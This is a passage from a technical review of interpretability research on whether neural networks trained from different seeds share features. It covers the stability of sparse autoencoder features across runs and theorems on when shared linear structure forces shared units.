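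The way SAEs are initialized can also make their features agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that public collection had started from the same random seed. They suspect this helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers.

Shared starting weights might also explain why, in McCann's results, SAEs trained separately on different Pythia models had closely matching decoder directions before any rotation. Their average best cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the models' residual streams were randomly rotated relative to each other, their features should point in unrelated directions, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.16.

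McCann interprets the result as showing that the SAEs' decoders match but their encoders don't. The paper doesn't state whether the SAEs began with the same weights. If they did, many directions may have barely changed during training, because each SAE was trained on only 65,536 tokens of text per model. In that case, the high similarity would not be evidence of shared features.

### Replies and more stable dictionaries

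Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs can be much more consistent than these results suggest. With suitable training choices, their TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached a consistency of 0.80. But this figure is the average cosine similarity of all matched pairs, while Paulo and Belrose count the pairs that pass a threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only 50% would count as shared.

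Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem on when sparse data have only one possible dictionary, and with artificial data made from 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered these features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But the researchers had given the TopK SAEs the correct number of features, both in total and active at once. Neither number is known for a real network.

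Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. They also compared several SAE designs on the same layer:

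| SAE design | Features active at a time | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. HierarchicalTopK and JumpReLU fall between it and the 64-feature TopK SAE on both measures. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Longer training improves stability up to a point, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

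The unstable features matter less to the network. They are active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Many unstable features respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable features more often respond to phrases and broader meanings.

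Unstable features from different SAEs also occupy similar subspaces, even though their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of 100 features in one plane and the rest in general position. The 80 features outside the plane recurred almost every time, but the 20 in it recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but learned different directions within it.

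The question about shared neurons also applies to SAE features. The answer is less clear for GPT-2 than for the artificial example, because GPT-2's unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions. Agreement on such a large subspace is much less specific than agreement on a plane.

A control experiment suggests that the stable features reflect what the language model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Checking stability across SAEs is therefore useful for filtering out features that interpretability scores alone would not exclude. But all the SAEs in such a test are trained on one language model, so a stable feature may still be missing from a model trained from another seed.

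A dictionary can be stable and still reconstruct activations well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK SAE and explained almost as much variance. The method requires training several SAEs first.

Finding the same features takes more data than achieving similar reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Low reconstruction error therefore can't establish that an SAE has found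 a reproducible set of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds as well as reconstruction error.

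## Theorems on when a shared span forces shared axes

Two layers can have the same span and the same geometry without sharing a single unit. Several theorems address when this is possible. The most direct is by Yamins and Nayebi, who proved in 2026 that if two networks agree up to a linear map at two successive layers, the units that the task requires must match one to one. But trained networks agree only approximately, and the approximate version of the theorem contains constants whose values are unknown.

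### Which changes of basis the next layer can undo

In a network with no nonlinearity, the next layer can undo any invertible change of basis A, just as it can undo a rotation. With a nonlinearity φ between the layers, this works only if A can pass through φ, meaning that some invertible matrix B satisfies

φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z.

The next layer can then absorb B⁻¹. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) identifies which matrices A qualify.

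| Nonlinearity | Changes that the next layer can undo for every input |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Sigmoid | Reordering the units |
| Gaussian bump | Reordering the units and flipping their signs |

For GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, the allowed changes are also combinations of reordering and rescaling, according to *Relative Representations* (2024).

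Rotating two units before a ReLU can change the span of their outputs. Suppose p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2 replace units a and b before the nonlinearity. ReLU(p) has a kink, a sudden change of slope, along the line a + b = 0. ReLU(a) has a kink only along a = 0, and ReLU(b) only along b = 0, so no weighted sum of the two can reproduce the kink in ReLU(p). For example, if a stays at 1 while b rises from −1.5 to −0.5, ReLU(a) stays at 1 and ReLU(b) stays at 0, but ReLU(p) rises from 0 to 0.35.

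Godfrey and colleagues compared two changes to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Before the ReLU, they either applied a random rotation to one layer's responses or randomly reordered them and rescaled them by positive factors. In both cases, they froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Rotation reduced accuracy much more than reordering and rescaling. Both changes disturb the layer, so disturbance and freezing alone can't explain the larger loss from rotation. Brown and colleagues' rotation experiment did not include this comparison.

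Removing the nonlinearity should remove the special status of the axes. Godfrey and colleagues found that rotation reduced the share of units that lined up with labelled visual concepts in a ResNet-50. Rotation did not reduce this share in a modified ResNet-50 with no ReLU at the end of its blocks, or in ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at that point.

These symmetries relate different weights that compute the same function, but networks trained from two seeds compute somewhat different functions, so they can differ in other ways too. When Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of networks together using only reordering and positive rescaling, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. An unrestricted linear map did clearly better, so the units of one network were not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's.

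### Agreement at two successive layers

Yamins and Nayebi ask when two different networks must share axes. They compare the networks' responses before the nonlinearity. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if a one-to-one affine map turns A's responses into B's for every input. They are strongly aligned if, in addition, each unit of A is a multiple of a unit of B, and no two units of A match the same unit of B.

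The theorem covers only "used" axes, those whose nonlinearity makes a difference. A ReLU axis is used if some inputs make it positive and others negative, the next layer gives it nonzero weight, and no other counted axis has its kink in the same place. A unit that is positive for every input doesn't qualify, because its ReLU never changes its value.

Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the given architecture can reach a loss of ε or less. If A reaches that loss, and A and B are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then

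share of A's axes that match ≥ m/d.

The proof compares the kinks in the two networks' next layers. As a function of this layer's responses, each network's next layer has kinks exactly where one of that network's used axes crosses zero. Weak alignment lets us express both networks in A's coordinates, and the map between the next layers can't remove a kink, so the two sets of kinks must coincide. If an axis of A and an axis of B are zero along the same flat boundary, one must be a multiple of the other.

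The rotated units p and q show how this rules out a different basis. Before the ReLU, they agree linearly with a and b. But if the next layer uses all the axes, A's next layer has kinks along a = 0 and b = 0, while B's has kinks along a + b = 0 and a − b = 0. Because the kinks are in different places, the networks can't also agree linearly at the next layer.

Suppose the layer has 100 units and the task requires each network to use at least 60 axes. If both layers agree exactly, at least 60 of A's units have a counterpart in B. The number may be higher, because the theorem matches every axis that A uses. If A uses 75, all 75 have counterparts, but the other 25 could differ completely between the networks. If the layer had 1,000 units and the task still required only 60 axes, the theorem would guarantee counterparts for only 6% of the units.

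The two networks that compute |x| earlier in this report share only one of their two units, which is consistent with the theorem. In one network, the unit ReLU(x + 1) is never switched off for x between −1 and 1, so it counts as unused. In the other, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have their kinks in the same place, so they count as one axis. The task therefore requires one used axis out of two, which matches the half of their axes that the networks share.

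Softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), is smooth, so it has no kinks to follow. Yamins and Nayebi instead show that each used unit contributes its own pattern of curvature, and that two sums of such patterns can be equal only if their terms match. The matched units are then identical, without any rescaling.

With ReLU, the multiple can be negative, which matters for experiments that record responses after the nonlinearity. For x between −1 and 1, |x| equals both 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 and 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 1. Under the theorem, x and −x are the same axis, but ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are active on opposite halves of the inputs. If x is uniformly distributed over this range, their correlation is −0.6. A matching procedure based on high positive correlations would miss this pair.

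Shared axes don't guarantee a shared geometry either, because the theorem doesn't depend on how many copies of an axis each network has. If network A has units a, a and b, and network B has units a, b and b, their axes are the same. But if a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the linear CKA between the networks is 0.8 rather than 1.

The theorem also implies that Li and colleagues' conclusion that networks share subspaces but not basis vectors can hold only approximately for the axes the networks use. If two networks had identical spans before the nonlinearity at successive layers, they would also have to share every used axis.

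### When the agreement is approximate

For real networks, Yamins and Nayebi give a version with errors. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which B's next weight matrix can stretch a vector. Then

share of axes that match with accuracy θ ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d).

The accuracy θ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means an exact match. For two units with mean zero, θ = 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, and θ = 0.5 to a correlation of 0.5. The constant κ indicates how much linear disagreement a mismatched axis must produce, and it depends on θ and on the set of networks under comparison.

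In the earlier example of a layer with 100 units and 60 required axes, if the combined error ‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂ is three times κ, the number of guaranteed axes falls from 60 to 51. If the error is eight times κ, the formula subtracts 64 axes and guarantees none. A small error in the linear fit is therefore reassuring only if κ isn't much smaller than the error.

The proof assumes that the networks and maps have bounded weights. It shows that κ can't be zero, because otherwise some sequence of mismatched networks would approach a pair that violates the exact theorem. Sufficiently close linear agreement therefore forces the required axes to match. But the proof gives no estimate of κ, so we can't use it to determine whether two actual ImageNet classifiers agree closely enough.

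### Working backwards from the output

The adjacent-layer theorem assumes that two networks agree linearly but doesn't explain why they would. Yamins and Nayebi's "zippering" theorem explains this by working backwards from a late layer. If two networks of the same depth are weakly aligned at that layer, and certain conditions hold at each earlier step, they are strongly aligned at all the earlier layers the theorem covers.

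The proof uses two expressions for the late layer's responses, one a weighted sum of A's activations in the previous layer and the other a weighted sum of B's. If the two sums can be equal only when their terms match, the units in that previous layer must match. The same argument then applies to the layer before that. The units match up to reordering in softplus networks, and up to reordering and positive rescaling in ReLU networks.

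This is harder than the adjacent-layer case because no linear map between the earlier layers is given. A unit deep in a ReLU network can cross zero along a boundary made of many flat pieces. Two networks might also compute the same output through different intermediate steps. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so a network can contain a layer of extra units that doesn't change its output.

Yamins and Nayebi exclude such cases by requiring each layer to be minimal. Every counted unit must affect the next layer and leave a trace that no other unit in its layer shares, and no group of units may cancel to a linear term. For ReLU, they also assume that all the pieces of one unit's boundary match pieces of a single unit's boundary in the other network, and that these pieces are enough to identify the unit. They acknowledge that the ReLU version needs stronger assumptions than the softplus version.

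Yamins and Nayebi prove that the theorem then holds "generically", meaning that the remaining exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Randomly chosen weights would almost never be exceptions, just as a point chosen at random in a square almost never falls on a given line. Training doesn't choose weights at random from the whole space, but they see no immediate reason why it should favour the exceptions, and they leave the question for future work.

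Small errors at the late layer can grow on the way back. If e is the error at layer s, the bound for an earlier layer r with d units is

share of axes that match with accuracy θ ≥ 1 − e²·L²ᵣ·…·L²ₛ₋₁ / ((1 − θ)²d).

Each L limits how much larger the error can be at one layer than at the next. Suppose e = 0.1, every L is 2, each layer has 100 units, and the required accuracy is 0.9. The guaranteed share is then 96% one layer back, 84% two layers back, 36% three layers back and zero four layers back.

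L may be large in practice for the same reason that networks seem to converge. As described earlier, each layer's weights seem to suppress directions specific to one seed. If a layer nearly erases a direction, large differences along it can become tiny at the next layer. If such differences can occur, L must be large enough to allow for them, and the guarantee weakens quickly as L grows.

The theorem also assumes more than equal performance. It requires the networks' late responses to agree up to an affine map on every input, whereas two equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that good performance on a hard task forces networks to share axes. The theorem supports this only when performance is good enough to make the networks' late responses nearly the same.

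### Units, heads and the residual stream

Yamins and Nayebi extend the theorems to transformers with ReLU or softplus MLPs. If two networks agree linearly at an MLP's input and output, and the MLP's hidden units are used, those units must match across the networks. Yamins and Nayebi expect similar results for GELU, which they discuss separately.

Attention heads can also match, but only as whole heads. The two matrices that produce a head's attention pattern affect it only through their product, and the same is true of the matrices that produce its output. The theorem therefore establishes a match between heads' attention patterns and outputs, but not between their internal coordinates. It also assumes that each head has a single counterpart in the other network that reproduces its behaviour, rather than several heads that reproduce it together.

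The axes of the residual stream don't have to match, even if the networks agree perfectly. For example, rotating a transformer's stream in the way described earlier gives an equivalent model that is weakly aligned with the original at every layer, but if the rotation mixes all the coordinates, none of the stream axes match.

This is consistent with the vision-transformer result, in which rotating the residual stream barely affected the match between seeds. Yamins and Nayebi predict that tests on other parts of a transformer would find shared axes. The GPT-2 studies partly support this prediction. Some MLP neurons match closely across seeds, but only a few percent pass the usual cutoff, far fewer than we would expect if most neurons were required and the linear agreement were close.

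Linear agreement at a later point in the residual stream can still imply linear agreement earlier, with some exceptions. LayerNorm discards any amount added equally to all coordinates, and Yamins and Nayebi use this to construct two blocks that produce identical outputs from inputs that no affine map relates. They prove that, under further conditions, such cases also occupy a set of zero volume.

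### Do trained networks satisfy the conditions?

Most units in an ordinary ReLU layer are probably used, since each is likely to be positive for some inputs, negative for others, and connected to the next layer. If the exact conditions held, nearly all of these units would have an exact counterpart in a network trained from another seed. The matching experiments found much looser agreement, so real networks must violate at least one condition.

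Exact linear agreement is the assumption that most obviously fails. In the networks of Thobani and colleagues, linear maps worked well but not perfectly before each nonlinearity. Superposition can make the disagreement much larger. In the earlier example, two networks store the same three features in two units but have different spans, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The required number of axes, m, is also unknown. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m is probably not a tiny fraction of the layer's width, because ResNets have fairly few units relative to the variety of images in ImageNet, and larger language models keep reaching lower losses. The second point is weaker, because a wider network might reach a lower loss by being easier to train, even if a narrower one could do as well in principle.

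One proposal is to estimate m by pruning units, narrowing individual layers or retraining narrower networks. These experiments can give an upper limit on m. If a network still reaches the target loss with 40 used axes, m is at most 40. But the guarantee needs a lower limit, and failing to train a network with 30 used axes to that loss doesn't prove that no such network exists. Counting the axes that a particular network uses avoids this problem, since the theorem matches all of them.

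Very wide networks are the least promising case. In the networks that Ito and colleagues trained with strong weight decay, most units barely responded to anything, so even perfect linear agreement might guarantee matches for only a small share of the layer's units.

Kapoor and colleagues' finding that most agreement between seeds appears within the first epoch is only weak evidence against the theorems, because it concerns geometry rather than axes. The theorems also describe solutions at a given loss, and don't predict when in training the agreement should appear. A better test would track both the linear error and the unit matches at each layer during training, and check whether the matches improve once the linear error becomes small.

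### How much freedom other theorems leave

Other theorems start from the networks' predictions or from assumptions about the data, and they differ in how closely they tie two networks' representations together. Suppose one network has units s and t. The table shows the units a second network might have under three degrees of agreement.

| Freedom that remains | Possible units in the second network | Same span? | Same units? |
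|---|---|---|---|
| Any reversible relabelling | s³ and t³ | Usually not | No |
| Any invertible linear map | s + 2t and s − t | Yes | No |
| Reordering and positive rescaling | 3t and s | Yes | Yes |

**Natural latents.** Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that allows any reversible relabelling. They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

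- X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known.
- Either observation alone is enough to determine the latent.

Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions. We can determine the temperature from either region alone, and given the temperature, the two states are independent.

If one agent's latent is natural, any latent in the other agent's model that meets the first condition must determine the natural latent. This is because all the information X₁ and X₂ share passes through the second agent's latent, and the natural latent is part of that shared information. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. These results hold approximately when the two conditions hold approximately.

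Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. An agent can use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. For the same reason, it can use X₂ instead. A latent that every such agent can recover must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the second condition.

The theorem determines which information the agents share, but not how they encode it. One model may contain the temperature and another its cube, and then even their spans would differ. The result is therefore not evidence for shared subspaces, let alone shared neurons. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent.

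**The last hidden layer.** If two networks give the same probabilities, their last hidden layers can differ only by a linear map, under a condition that Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, make precise. They study models in which the probability of an answer y for an input x is proportional to

exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the last hidden representation and g(y) is a vector for the answer. Most classifiers and language models have this form, including GPT-2.

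If two models f and f′ give equal probabilities, the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers is also equal. Taking logarithms gives

(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) · f′(x).

Each pair of answers gives one linear equation. With enough independent equations, we can solve for f′(x) and find that it equals an invertible matrix times f(x), where the matrix is the same for every x.

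An M-dimensional representation needs at least M + 1 possible answers. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are enough for a final layer of 512 units, but CIFAR-10's ten classes cover at most nine dimensions. Language models with tens of thousands of possible tokens easily meet this requirement.

The result can't determine the axes, because we can multiply f by any invertible matrix and adjust g to keep every probability the same. It applies only to the last representation, but it could provide the starting point for the zippering theorem, which would then constrain the axes of earlier layers. The two theorems together would still require two networks to give the same probabilities for every input.

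*Complete or Sparse* gives conditions under which networks agree up to a linear map and conditions under which they agree on single units. It assumes that the data come from hidden variables and that the label probabilities depend on weighted sums of those variables. If a layer has at least as many units as there are independent sums, every optimal network represents those sums linearly. Any remaining dimensions that the output ignores can contain anything, including nonlinear functions, and may differ between seeds.

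With too few units, the best representation is generally nonlinear. The study tested this with labels that depended on eight independent sums. A nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one with two, four or six dimensions, and both predicted the labels almost perfectly with eight or ten. Two networks trained from different seeds may therefore fail to agree linearly in a layer that is too narrow for its task, even if both are optimal.

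For each unit to carry one hidden variable, the theorem needs much more:

- The hidden variables are non-negative and follow a particular sparse distribution.
- The layer has exactly as many units as there are variables.
- The units' outputs are non-negative.
- Among equally accurate solutions, training selects the one with the smallest activity.

All optimal networks then agree up to reordering and positive rescaling. In simulations, moderate departures from some of the assumptions about the distribution had little effect on the alignment, but allowing negative hidden variables weakened it substantially. We don't know how many hidden variables lie behind real photographs or text, so we can't check whether a layer has the right width.

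When there are more sparse variables than independent sums of them, single units generally mix the variables, but the variables may still be recoverable. In simulations, a sparse decoder trained on the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without access to the true variables did worse, with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time and less when more were active. These results support using sparse autoencoders, but also suggest that recoverable features may be hard to find in practice.

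### Are interpretable units easier to match?

If single units in two networks carry the same hidden variables, the units that carry them most cleanly should have the closest counterparts in the other network. *Complete or Sparse* tests this prediction on real models by giving each unit an automatic interpretability score and finding its highest absolute correlation with any unit in another model.

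Interpretability and best match were positively related in all 12 comparisons among the vision models VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. The relation was weaker among the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. In recordings from two macaques, with 58 and 110 neurons, the correlations between the two measures were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant.

The result fits Gurnee and colleagues' observation that the neurons GPT-2 models share across seeds tend to be easy to interpret. But the models in the newer test differ in architecture and sometimes in training method, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. It also shows only that interpretable units match better than other units, not that they match closely.

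The relation could have other explanations. For example, a unit that responds to a conspicuous property, such as a common texture, might be both easy to describe and correlated with many units in the other model. Rotating one model's units and repeating the comparison would show whether the interpretable units match particular counterparts or just correlate with signals that are widespread in the other model.

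### Training objectives that select the axes

A training objective can also fix the axes without relying on a nonlinearity. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, study networks trained to minimize the sum of the losses from using only the first unit, only the first two units, and so on up to the full layer.

If data have two independent directions, one with variance 4 and the other with variance 1, a linear autoencoder with two units can reconstruct them perfectly in any basis. If the first unit must also reconstruct the data alone, by projecting them onto a single direction, the remaining error is 1 for the high-variance direction, 2.5 for a direction halfway between the two, and 4 for the low-variance direction. Only the first choice is optimal, so every run that reaches the optimum has the same first axis, apart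 from its sign.

Talukder and colleagues prove that the units of a linear autoencoder, for any number of units, follow the data's principal components in order, provided that the decoder's directions are perpendicular with length 1 and that no two of these components have the same variance. Two ideal runs would therefore agree unit by unit without any reordering.

Common versions of the method train only selected prefixes, such as the first two, four and eight units. This fixes the span of each block of units but allows free rotation within it. Two runs could share the span of units 3 and 4, for instance, without sharing either unit.

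In experiments on artificial data and small pictures of clothing, training every prefix produced axes close to the principal components. The match weakened for later components, whose variances were small and nearly equal. When the objective was to separate classes instead of reconstructing the data, the axes aligned with the directions that best separate the classes. This agreement was nearly perfect on the artificial data but weaker on the pictures. Talukder and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to training that didn't reach the optimum.

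They also trained a nonlinear classifier on handwritten digits. Units with larger average responses were usually better at distinguishing digits on their own. The rank correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.850 for a method that penalised later units more heavily. The order of the units therefore reflected their usefulness for the task. They did not test whether nonlinear networks trained from different seeds learned the same units in the same order.
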